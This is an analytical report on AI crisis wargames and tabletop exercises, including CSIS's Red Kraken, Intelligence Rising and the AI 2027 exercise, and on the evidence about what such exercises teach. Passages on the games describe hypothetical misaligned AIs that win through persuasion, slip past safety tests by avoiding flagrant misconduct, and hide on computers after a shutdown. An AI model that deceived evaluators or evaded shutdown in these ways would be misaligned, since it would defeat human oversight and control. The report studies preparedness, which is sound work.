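CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game on 21 July 2026 in which members of the US House of Representatives rehearsed a more conventional conflict, with China. A bipartisan group from the Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party played the US government, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent chose its attacks in response to the members' decisions, which made the event a wargame, although CSIS calls it a tabletop exercise.

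The game opened in the summer of 2027. Chinese forces had effectively quarantined Taiwan, and US intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that American forces would need. Beijing aimed to delay the American deployment and create political pressure inside the United States.

Each side had a limited supply of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, ship-tracking systems, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five concerned AI and related data: stolen login details, misinformation, false sensor readings, logistics planning software, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

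In the first move, the members spread their defences across both groups of targets. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept moving. In the second move, the members protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. The agent attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the technology companies that connect shippers, carriers, terminals and government customers. In the third move, the members still tried to defend a wide range of targets but left AI-enabled logistics software undefended. Red Kraken attacked it, including the data the software used to forecast demand, schedule cargo and decide where to send scarce transport.

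Corrupted data could be harder to deal with than a closed port. A port closure is obvious, but ammunition may go to the wrong terminal for some time before anybody suspects the scheduling software. Staff may then have to stop using software that still works properly, because they can no longer tell which outputs to trust.

CSIS concluded that Beijing could slow American mobilisation by combining long-standing access to networks, selective disruption and manipulated data, while leaving Washington unsure of Beijing's intentions. The aim of delay was part of the scenario, so it was not a finding of the game. The agent's choice of methods is more interesting, but the rules strongly influenced that too.

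An attacker who sees the defence first can always win somewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that each side had 20 tokens. If the defenders put two on each of the ten targets, the attacker needs five to win one and can win four. If the defenders put four on each of five targets and none on the rest, the attacker can win all five undefended targets with three tokens each. Red Kraken used the members' moves to choose its own, so its drift towards undefended software was close to what the scoring rewarded. That drift alone doesn't show that Chinese planners would make the same choice.

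CSIS also found the agent effective at mimicking Beijing, citing similar Chinese operations in the past. But the agent's training included past operations, so some resemblance was to be expected, and one game cannot establish how far to trust AI players.

Several of CSIS's recommendations would be sensible regardless of how well the agent imitated China. Federal agencies could map the commercial software and cloud services that military mobilisation depends on. Contracts could require suppliers to keep backups that an attacker cannot alter and a manual procedure for moving cargo when the software fails. CSIS also wants Congress to renew the law on sharing cybersecurity information for longer than a few months at a time, and to extend cybersecurity grants for state and local governments.

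CSIS's most unusual proposal is to test a bill's provisions against an AI opponent while Congress is still drafting it. For a bill that paid for better port security, the organisers could give the defenders extra tokens at ports and see whether the AI attacked the railways instead. This could reveal a loophole a committee had missed. It could not show whether the money would make ports more secure, because someone has to decide beforehand how many tokens a million dollars buys. CSIS suggests that Congress do this work with think tanks like itself, so lawmakers would want someone without a stake in the games to examine the rules.

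### What other governments have rehearsed

NATO has also run an exercise with a live opponent. *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes a three-day exercise at the NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Ukrainian specialists played the fictional country Karti, which was attacking its fictional neighbour Perantsa. They caused power cuts, flooding and a banking failure, and spread AI-generated messages on social media to turn the public against Perantsa's government. The NATO teams successfully defended critical infrastructure in two of the three scenarios.

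Yvonne Rotter, a German lieutenant colonel who directs the armed forces' Centre for Digitalisation, thought the Ukrainians were more creative, faster and better at using AI. She mainly criticised the NATO side's coordination, saying that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other" and do not always agree on what to tell the public. Some participants joined remotely from their own countries, and the teams had trouble synchronising their responses across time zones. The exercise supports FDD's call for more practice, but most of the faults Rotter described would have hurt the defenders even if people, not AI, had written all the false messages.

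The disinformation was also easier to cope with than real disinformation, because players knew that the messages were false and that the exercise would end on the third day. Experts quoted in the Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation* acknowledged that such games can only partly reproduce Russia's campaigns. Still, the exercise went further than an earlier NATO cyber exercise, which GZERO Media reported included no AI-enabled attacks.

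The European Union holds much larger exercises, but they cover cyber crises in general. Its cybersecurity agency led Cyber Europe on 10 and 11 June 2026, with more than 5,000 participants, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). The scenario was a series of attacks on rail and shipping networks. Agence Europe's *EU tests Cybersecurity Reserve in joint exercise simulating cyberattacks on rail networks* reported that the EU tested its crisis plan and, for the first time, a reserve of cybersecurity help for countries under attack. These arrangements might supply part of what the FlowGPT players wanted, a way for allies to start cooperating quickly. They would help repair damaged systems but not persuade a developer to restrict its model.

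The finance ministries and central banks of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, can also build on an earlier cyber exercise. In 2026 they rehearsed a large cyberattack on all seven countries at once with bank supervisors and market authorities (Bank of Canada, 2026). Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that they had decided at an October meeting in Bangkok to hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks against the financial system (Colliander, 2026, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*). The official communiqué was more cautious, recording a discussion of frontier AI and of ways to strengthen collective preparation. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* treated this as only partial confirmation of the plan. Officials had not announced a date by 17 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

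Britain's public work is mostly about longer-term policy. The Government Office for Science has published five AI scenarios for departments to test their policies against (Aldane, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight agency, offers four scenarios for a similar purpose in *Foresight on AI* (2026). A department could use these to choose a crisis to rehearse, but neither set is an exercise. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates Britain's response to national emergencies, does not seem to have published an account of an AI crisis exercise.

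There is also little public information about exercises by Asian governments. ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector* (2026) covers a national cyber crisis, and Japan will presumably take part in the G7 exercises, but there seems to be no published Asian equivalent of the FlowGPT sessions. There also appears to be no public record of the US Principals Committee itself rehearsing an AI crisis. RAND's exercises only simulated such a meeting, and their participants could not commit the government to anything. Governments have good reasons to keep such exercises secret, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that none took place.

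### Would another country have asked for something else?

The groups asked for very different things, and their scenarios explain the differences more simply than national character does. The Europeans, who knew from the start that criminals were misusing FlowGPT, wanted thresholds and independent tests. The Canadians discussed systems that one country could not contain alone, so it is unsurprising that they wanted international agreements. The Americans in Robot Insurgency wanted to know who had attacked them, because Smith and colleagues had hidden the attacker's identity.

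RAND's American exercises show that what players ask for depends strongly on the crisis they face. Players in Viral Uplift put disease surveillance and early warning first, although they came from much the same circles as those in Robot Insurgency. Changing the scenario affected priorities more than any difference these exercises can show between Washington and Berlin.

Some differences between the exercises probably come from how much power each country has, and these seem likely to remain even if every government played the same scenario. An American President can summon the heads of several frontier AI companies, while a Dutch prime minister may have to ask Washington to help reach them. The Canadian remark about staying on the Americans' good side would make no sense in an American exercise.

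Participants on both sides of the Atlantic wanted to know more about AI systems without relying on their developers. American players in Two Moonshots wanted the government to track frontier AI, European players wanted to evaluate its risks, and Canadian participants wanted to monitor its capabilities. This shared request is more likely to reflect a general need than a request made by only one group, although the organisers of these exercises all work on AI policy and may have invited people who already agreed.

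RAND could separate the effects of country and scenario fairly easily by exchanging scripts. A group in Washington would play the FlowGPT scenario, with a company funded by the US government, and a group in Berlin would play Robot Insurgency. If the Americans then spent their time on thresholds and the Germans on attribution, the script would explain most of the difference. If the Germans still worried mainly about how to reach the developer, that would be better evidence of a European problem than the present results.

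## What do longer games between rival governments and companies show?

In games between rival teams, players create most of the crises for one another, whereas in the FlowGPT sessions and RAND's American exercises the crisis is scripted. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of the game Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to hold back Chinese AI. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories.

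Because a Chinese team was also playing, the American team had to deal with its reaction to the ban. But the moderator decided how much the ban raised the odds of an invasion, so the episode is evidence both of what an American team might try and of what one moderator believed about Beijing.

Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) say in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that such a game is worth running when several parties are reacting to one another, nobody has a good list of the available choices, and the parties are in conflict over something likely to bring large changes. The race to build advanced AI fits this description well. An analyst working alone can list what the US government might do, but will struggle to follow four organisations through several rounds of moves and countermoves.

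### How Intelligence Rising works

Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), got the idea for his game in 2017 from a three-person role-play in Oxford. The role-play "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page on the game. For the next two years, Avin's version had almost no rules. Players chose their roles and attempted whatever they liked, and the facilitator decided what happened. Avin and colleagues told players to be realistic but not too cautious, so that about one in ten of their actions would be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening in reality.

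In one of these games, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a basic income that kept most people content, and China preparing for a small city on Mars. Someone had built AGI, and estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. Such games produced plenty of ideas, but they differed so much that Avin and colleagues found it hard to see patterns in them.

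They therefore fixed the teams and wrote rules for research. In the version that Gruetzemacher and colleagues later studied, four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Two or three people usually share a team, and a game takes about four hours. The designers had tried other actors in the early games, but players who could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. Leaving them out is reasonable for a short game, but it means that the game cannot show whether countries like Canada or the Netherlands could broker a deal between the superpowers.

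Each turn represents two years and has three steps:

1. The teams negotiate, openly or in private.
2. Every team commits to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. It can keep either part secret.
3. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, announces the public results and tells teams privately how their secret moves went.

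Research follows a technology tree, a diagram in which each advance unlocks later ones. The top of the tree is radically transformative AI (RTAI), the designers' term for AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has scores for military power, soft power, cyber power and budget, which the facilitator uses to judge whether an action succeeds. New AI products also create problems such as disinformation, which reduce global stability if nobody deals with them. When a team deploys RTAI, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

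One online game, which its players wrote up afterwards, shows how these rules work together. The American team spent six years of game time negotiating a treaty under which both governments and both companies would stop most research into new AI capabilities. The treaty had no inspectors, and companies outside it continued their research. China secretly built up cyber power and came close to winning, because a team could win by staying three points ahead of everyone else in one kind of power for a full turn. To prevent this, the Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet's development of cyber weapons, which breached the treaty. Alphabet then openly began work on AGI as well. China attacked the company's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. China ended up ruling the world with the help of an AI that turned out to be safe, which was decided by rolling a ten-sided die.

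The sequence is believable in some respects. Each team had a reason for its move, and the player running Alphabet was shocked by how quickly China attacked. But the Americans broke their own treaty partly to stop China from reaching a three-point lead, and no real government faces a rule like that. One of the American players also noticed that the rules allowed one team to win or everybody to lose, but gave the teams no way to win together.

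### What three facilitators noticed in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues covered almost 200 hours of games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Their data are the recollections of three senior facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, rather than coded transcripts. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, but only 17 forms exist. Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The facilitators then separately listed lessons for policymakers, recurring storylines and changes in their own thinking, and worked together to sort these answers into groups.

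Listing the answers separately gave some protection against one person steering the others, but it could not produce reliable frequencies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are reporting an impression when they write that something happened in "most" games or "quite a few", and 26 of the games have no form to check it against.

They acknowledge other weaknesses. The three facilitators had helped design the game and co-wrote the study. They were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and had swapped lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers would be. They also ruled differently on some actions, including attempts to nationalise a company. The players were mostly young, educated, affluent people from Europe and North America, many of them already interested in the risks of AI.

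When research was public, a race between the companies almost always followed. Company teams told governments that safety was important, then cut corners on it near the end. No team in any of the games delayed deploying RTAI because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This is probably the study's most reliable observation, because a facilitator is more likely to remember a single exception than to count accurately how often something happened. It is also surprising, given how many players knew about AI safety. Some groups paused earlier, before anyone had reached AGI, and their games often ended better.

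In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to prevent it from deploying RTAI. In others, several teams finished their systems in the same final turn. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the world survives 70% of the time with one system, 49% with two, and about 34% with three. The players chose to race, but the rule that each system rolls separately determined how dangerous it was to have several winners.

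**Fragile agreements.** Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly, and usually at least one party broke it. The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply, and makes cheating harder if the teams have put more work into verification. The question itself might give players the idea of cheating. Players who cheat in the last turn also face no later consequences, whereas a real government that breaks a treaty still has to deal with its neighbours the following year. The number of broken treaties is therefore poor evidence of how often real governments would cheat. A more useful finding is that teams that left negotiations until the endgame usually ran out of time to reach terms both governments could accept.

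**Cybersecurity.** Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Late in a game, one bloc often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, so a single theft could erase years of advantage. Teams that had concentrated on research were often unprepared. The facilitators also thought that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armed forces, perhaps because teams could do it in secret. This pattern seems to depend less on the rules than the others do, since copying a finished model could also be much cheaper than developing one in the real world.

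**Sudden crises.** In about a third of the most recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan and take over its factories. The loss of chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the two sides trust each other less. American elections could be just as disruptive. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president often ended the previous government's agreements, and Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that the race was "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". But players differed greatly in how they portrayed a new Republican president, and even American players had trouble switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's.

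There is more reason to doubt the finding that China behaved more predictably than the United States and took safety at least as seriously. None of the games was for a client in China. Twenty-one of the 43 games were in Britain and seven were in the United States, and most of the rest were elsewhere in Europe or online. The finding mainly shows how a largely Western group of people interested in AI imagines the Chinese government.

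Some of the other patterns follow quite closely from the rules. The table lists four, each with a rule change that designers could make to test whether the pattern persists.

| Pattern | Rule that encourages it | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments respond too late | Companies create problems unless governments act early, and a team has only two policy actions for every two years | Give government teams four actions |
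| China takes control of its companies more easily | An American attempt has to pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts | Add a check for resistance inside China |
| American policy swings while China's stays steady | Dice help decide a US presidential election every second turn | Roll for a leadership struggle in Beijing as well |
| AI advances faster than anyone can adapt | The designers set progress faster than their own median forecasts | Play the same game at half the speed |

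A realistic rule can still produce a result by itself. An American president would face Congress and the courts, for example, but a game that includes this obstacle is not evidence that it exists. The game instead shows how players respond to it. They could have tried to act before problems appeared, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that they seldom did, even after the same cycle had repeated several times.

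The designers made AI progress fast to show players that it might exceed their expectations, and by 2024 they found this pace surprisingly accurate. They deserve some credit for that, but an accurate pace does not make their rules about treaties or war more reliable. The game also missed some important developments. It included start-ups only as outside shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that small companies were producing the best AI systems by the time they wrote.

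### Starting from *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, runs an exercise that covers months instead of a decade. It begins in April 2027 of that scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, Parzival's advertisement for a session in Munich, quotes the project's reasons for starting there. The designers considered this the last point at which their forecast was anywhere close to robust, and they expected governments to consider extreme measures soon afterwards.

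Players can take the roles of national leaders, company heads or a newspaper. In the session Adler described, one of the dozen or so players represented everyone who works on AI safety. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* said a full game takes more than six hours, but felt they had learned about as much from a 90-minute session of The Endgame. The Munich group planned a quicker version in which each month of game time would take ten minutes.

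The person playing the AI draws its goals at random from a distribution of goals that may be compatible with human interests, opposed to them, or a mixture of both. This is a fair way to represent uncertainty about what goals an advanced AI would have, but the designers still decide how likely dangerous goals are.

According to the project's description, most games end with somebody developing superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, sometimes an invasion of Taiwan, and in a few games a third world war. It would be more surprising if most groups did not reach superintelligence, because AI is already speeding up AI research when the game opens. A game that resembles *AI 2027* also does not independently confirm that scenario, because *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and the exercise now takes its opening from the scenario.

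### Who asks for the pause?

One participant has described two variants that the project also plays, each with different starting assumptions. In "Plan A", the American president is more worried about AI, and more competent, than the designers expect, and the United States leads an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the worried and competent one, and it will accept neither an AI takeover nor American dominance. Other players act as they think their real counterparts would.

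The humans won easily in Plan A because they managed to pause. In Optimal China, the AIs won easily.

The participant attributed the difference to what each government could offer. In Plan A, the United States was ahead and could have tried to win the race at some risk, so China was willing to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the benefits. When China made a counterproposal, even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it against the Americans. In Optimal China, Beijing had much less computing power and international influence. Even if it put all its effort into catching up, it could still have nothing to offer an American government that did not take the danger seriously.

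This argument about bargaining is useful and does not depend on the dice. It suggests that a pause would be much harder to negotiate if only the country that was behind wanted it. But it compares two games with separately drawn AI goals, so other differences may have contributed to the opposite endings. Another participant thought China could have played more boldly and sought a deal earlier. China had little time, since the game started only about nine months before superintelligence. Starting two years earlier would have given China more chances to find partners, and might have changed the ending even if its goals had stayed the same.

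The designers' assumptions about what AI can do also affect the results. In Optimal China, the AIs gained much of their influence through persuasion, because every important leader relied on AI advisers. The participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. A group that assumed less persuasive AIs might have won from the same position. American companies' safety tests also failed to detect the AI's desire for power, because they looked for flagrant misconduct that this AI would have avoided anyway. That outcome depends on a judgement about the tests, but real companies can check whether their own tests would miss the same thing.

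### Exploration and prediction

Designers reasonably answer the charge that their games are unrealistic by saying that they want to explore possible futures, not predict the actual one. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players of Intelligence Rising, introduces the game as a "sandbox for exploring futures". By this standard, an unlikely ending is not a failure if it shows players a danger or an option they had overlooked. Avin and colleagues also point out in every debrief that technological progress is sped up in the game.

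The reply does not cover every use of the games. CSER says Intelligence Rising is partly meant to make RTAI and its risks feel more plausible. Players who come away finding a danger more plausible have changed their estimate of its likelihood, whatever the designers call the exercise. Kokotajlo and colleagues said that *AI 2027* aimed at predictive accuracy and that wargames helped inform it. The AI Futures Project now hopes to reach millions of people with an online version in which language models play the other characters, according to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*. Without a facilitator to explain which assumptions produced the ending, players could easily mistake it for a forecast.

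The games are most useful for exploration when they reveal an interaction that can be checked by other means. In the Optimal China game, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, and Taiwan became more important. To see why, suppose Taiwan's factories produce enough chips each month to add 3% to the world's computing power. If strikes destroy 70% of the existing stock, the same monthly output adds 10% to what remains. A government that bombed data centres to slow an AI race would therefore also give its rivals a stronger reason to seize Taiwan. This holds whether or not such strikes are likely.

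Games can also draw attention to a neglected option. After watching losing teams attack out of fear that a rival's AI would dominate them permanently, the three facilitators came to think that governments need an agreement to protect one another's independence after RTAI arrives. Unlike a promise to share safety research, this agreement would address the motive for the attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that they do not know what would stop the winner from breaking it. Diplomats and engineers would have to work that out outside the games.

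If 20 of 43 games ended in war, that would not mean the real chance of war was 47%, because the share depends on who comes, how long they play and what the referee thinks is realistic. The designer's rules can also change the results. Suppose a ten-sided die decides whether an AI is safe, and any roll of four or more counts as safe. The chance of a good result is 70%. If the designer raises the threshold to seven, it falls to 40%, although no player has done anything differently.

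This problem remains even without dice. Contrary Research offers a five-team game inspired by *AI 2027* in which an AI game master decides the results and luck plays no part. The results then depend on one language model's judgment, which may be harder to inspect than a table of odds. But different referees could be useful for comparison. Designers could add a treaty protecting every country's independence to Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures exercise and Contrary's game, and have similar groups play each one with and without it. If losing teams attacked less often with the treaty under all three sets of rules, diplomats would have a better reason to start drafting one.

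## What do participants learn?

Players can enjoy an AI crisis exercise and feel much better prepared afterwards, yet handle a later crisis no better than colleagues who did not take part. Researchers often separate these outcomes using the four levels of the Kirkpatrick model of training. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) applied the model to a terrorist attack in Manchester. The table compares what would count as evidence at each level with what is public about the AI exercises.

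| Level | Evidence that an AI exercise worked | What is public so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions: participants liked it | Ratings and comments after the session | Praise and some criticism from individual players |
| Learning: they know more | Better answers to questions such as who may order a shutdown | Players' own accounts and facilitators' impressions |
| Behaviour: they act differently later | Officials who write a missing plan or contact a company because of the exercise | A few follow-up plans, such as CISA's playbook, with no comparison group |
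| Results: the organisation performs better | A faster or less harmful response | Apparently nothing |

Organisers do not seem to have tested players before and after an AI exercise, or contacted them months later to find out what they had done since. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to places where they "believe" Intelligence Rising taught players how complex and uncertain AI governance is, but this is the facilitators' own opinion. Smith and colleagues listed what Robot Insurgency's players asked for, but some players may have wanted those things before they arrived, so the list doesn't show what the exercise taught them.

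### First-hand accounts

Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that playing the AI in the *AI 2027* simulation changed how he thinks about AI risk. He already believed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, but he valued having to work out how to succeed as a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those of the people around it. This benefit is plausible, because someone who works on AI safety usually looks at the defences from the defenders' side and could well notice a gap after an afternoon of trying to get past them.

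Adler is the best judge of whether his thinking changed, so his report is good evidence that it did. It does not show whether his new view is more accurate, and he cannot tell from his own experience whether an afternoon's argument with the same dozen people would have changed his mind as much. To judge whether the game changed his behaviour, one would have to compare what he worked on afterwards with a guess at what he would have done without it.

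*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, an essay by a player in another game, describes a worse outcome. The AI openly went rogue, and the players, who included well-known AI thinkers and former officials, shut down AI internationally by unplugging the servers. This took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. At the end, the players largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everybody and that they had lost.

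The delay is a more useful lesson than the defeat, because officials can compare it with how long governments have taken to agree on other emergency measures. The defeat depended on the players' opinion of what a superintelligence could do, which they could have formed without playing. But if the game used rounds of a few months, as Adler's did, the delay may have been as short as a single turn.

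Other players have criticised particular features, such as the AIs' persuasiveness in Optimal China and the improvised rulings in The Endgame. Entirely negative accounts are hard to find, perhaps because people who regret playing a game are unlikely to write about it.

### Confidence rises more easily than knowledge

Health services have studied their exercises for much longer. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues reviewed 86 studies, about three-quarters of them American, in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017). Straight after an exercise, participants generally knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent and confident. Very few studies examined later work or a real emergency, so it was unclear whether the gains lasted or improved anyone's response. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*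 (2025), Chambers, Khan and colleagues still described research on how exercises affect real emergencies as underdeveloped. They found 15 studies on how to run exercises well, ten of which described a single exercise each.

*Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, a small study of doctors training in emergency medicine, shows why the levels need separate measures. Eighteen doctors took part, and 13 answered the survey afterwards. Their confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, and all of them agreed that a tabletop exercise was an effective way to teach, but their scores on the knowledge test went from 63% to only 64%. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest gain in knowledge, but an organiser who had asked only about confidence and satisfaction would have judged the exercise a success.

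The same caution applies to larger programmes. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after national tabletop exercises in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency. They may have been right, but the figure only measures how prepared they felt.

More realistic exercises do not guarantee learning either. *The Effectiveness of Functional Exercises for Teaching Method Disaster Medicine* tested 48 medical students before and after a functional exercise. Their scores rose on safety but fell on patient care.

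Evaluators can also easily claim success at the upper levels without measuring them. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses during a competitive tabletop exercise*, reported positive outcomes at all four levels for a competition among 90 Chinese nurses. The nurses did like the competition. But the researchers assessed learning by asking the nurses to rate their own knowledge, and behaviour by asking them about the teaching, because they could not observe them at work. For results, they counted disaster-related activities at the nurses' 30 institutions during 2025, including 15 emergency drills, without comparing them with an earlier year or with other institutions. An ethics committee approved the study only on 31 July, so some of those activities probably came before the exercise. A government could make the same mistake by counting,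 as results of an exercise, all the meetings on AI that its departments held that year.

### Two months before the Manchester bombing

Better evidence on behaviour comes from Manchester, where a real attack followed soon after two exercises. On 22 March 2017, 108 health staff, mostly commanders, attended Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop exercise on a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Exercise Socrates, a week later, was a real-time rehearsal of the plan with 187 simulated casualties from a fictional attack on the airport. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. The health service used the new plan in its response.

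Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 staff who had responded to that year's attacks, all but seven of them in Manchester. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The survey had 18 main measures, including how clear people's roles were and how well they and their organisations had performed. The groups differed significantly only on how well people felt their own training had prepared them. Those who had taken part in an exercise gave an average rating of 3.61, against 3.06 for those who had not.

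This apparently weak support for exercises may understate their benefit, because staff who had not taken part were working beside colleagues who had. One consultant recalled that some of them were glad to have somebody there who knew what to do. If one trained person steadies a whole team, comparing its members will show little difference. But some staff had actively wanted to take part in the exercises, and they might have coped better anyway.

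The interviews with 21 of the Manchester responders contain more specific claims. One said the exercise had taught them to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and that they had made different decisions that night because of it. Another thought the health service would not have followed the new plan without the confidence it had gained from Socrates. These claims are more convincing than a general feeling of readiness because they could be checked against hospital records and colleagues' accounts. Still, the study relies on what staff remembered and believed, so it goes too far in calling its evidence "strong" and "objective".

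The results were less encouraging for tabletop exercises. Of the 20 respondents who had attended only the live exercise, 19 said it had made a difference to their response. Two of the five who had attended only the tabletop exercise said the same of it. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and commanders may have had less to practise than hospital staff. But most AI exercises so far have been discussions, so the benefits of live practice may not carry over to them.

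### How long do the gains last?

One Manchester responder panicked for a couple of minutes, then found the card listing their duties and "fell into training mode". The exercise had taken place two months earlier, and the responder did not know whether they would have done the same after six months.

Most of the evidence follows participants for about six months at most. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents*, a systematic review, included six studies that followed participants after the training. Some sessions of two to five hours improved knowledge and perceived preparedness for up to six months. In another programme, staff who held weekly "disaster huddles" of about seven minutes became more accurate at triage, or sorting casualties by urgency, over 26 weeks. An AI emergency office could do something similar with little effort by asking its duty officers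 one question a week, such as whom they would call if a particular company's model escaped.

Confidence gained in training seems to fade slowly. In *Simulation Improves Internal Medicine Resident Confidence*, doctors practised using defibrillators and similar equipment. Their average confidence score rose from 16.7 to 23.5, then fell to 21.2 after six months and 21.0 after 11 months, so just over 60% of the gain remained. But only 21 of the 38 doctors answered the last survey. Doctors may also use these skills again, whereas an official might go years without using anything learned in an exercise about rogue AI.

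Missing replies are a common problem. *A Statewide Collaboration to Deliver and Evaluate a Pediatric Critical Care Simulation* reports follow-up answers from only 43 participants (23%) in a simulation course for ambulance staff. Of those, 47% still scored higher at six months than before the course, and 42% had used something from it at work. If people who had forgotten the material were less likely to reply, the true figures are lower.

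A randomised trial gives a cleaner comparison, although its participants were teenagers. Moradian and Mehraein Nazdik (2019), in *Game versus Lecture-Based Learning in Disaster Risk Education*, assigned classes of Iranian school pupils to a 90-minute lecture or a 90-minute game in which one pupil managed a model city after an earthquake. Each group had 166 pupils. Two months later, the lecture group's average test score had risen from 32.6% to 50.1%, and the game group's from 39.6% to 69.4%. The game group's gain was about 12 percentage points larger. However, the game group also started seven points ahead, which suggests that randomisation had not evened out differences between the classes.

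This trial is some of the best evidence that playing through a crisis can teach more than hearing about one. But it measured factual knowledge, and officials in an AI crisis would also need judgement. There seem to be no similar trials of cyber incident exercises, which is unfortunate because many AI scenarios begin with a cyberattack.

### Knowing whom to call

Some benefits, such as new working relationships, may not show up in a knowledge test. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) draws lessons from 31 exercises with American health departments and gives building relationships as one purpose of such programmes. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants named relationships across sectors and countries among the most useful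 things they gained. In Manchester, a responder said that many people in their huge hospital never met and had no idea what the others did.

These contacts could matter even more in an AI crisis, because the people who understand a model work for a company and those with legal powers work for the government. Organisers could measure the benefit quite easily by asking participants, before the exercise and again six months later, to name the person they would call at each organisation. They could then check whether the name was right and whether the two had spoken since. Counting contacts who had changed jobs as losses would show how often the group needs to meet.

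Participants can also learn who holds which authority. The review *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* describes a programme that combined a broadcast with a tabletop exercise and helped participants understand decision makers' roles in the chain of command. It also reports that two hours was too short to be really effective, and RAND's AI sessions last two hours.

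In AI exercises, there is a particular risk that participants will learn something false about who has the authority to act. If a confident player says that the Commerce Department can order a data centre to disconnect, and nobody else knows that this is wrong, a dozen officials may go on believing it unless the organisers correct the mistake before they leave.

### Do exercises persuade players of their authors' premises?

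Players can also absorb the scenario writers' beliefs. They usually agree to accept the scenario's premises, such as the pace of AI progress in Adler's game or the agents' escape in Robot Insurgency, then spend hours working out what follows. By the end, the premises may feel like things they have learned.

A tabletop exercise can teach players about a crisis, but it can also make the crisis seem more likely without giving them evidence that it is. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI will escape human control within a few years, and a 20% chance that an escape would lead to catastrophe, which makes the overall chance of catastrophe 2%. During an exercise, the official discovers that nobody knows who can order a shutdown, and raises the chance that an escape would lead to catastrophe to 40%. This doubles the overall chance to 4%, for a good reason. But if the official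 also raises the chance of an escape to 30%, because one now seems easy to imagine, the overall chance becomes 12%. The exercise provides no evidence for the rise from 4% to 12%, since the escape happened only because it was in the script.

Persuasion is sometimes justified. An official who had never thought about loss of control might have started with too low an estimate of the risk, and the experts in the room may give good reasons for raising it. The official should then be able to repeat those reasons to a sceptical colleague without mentioning the game.

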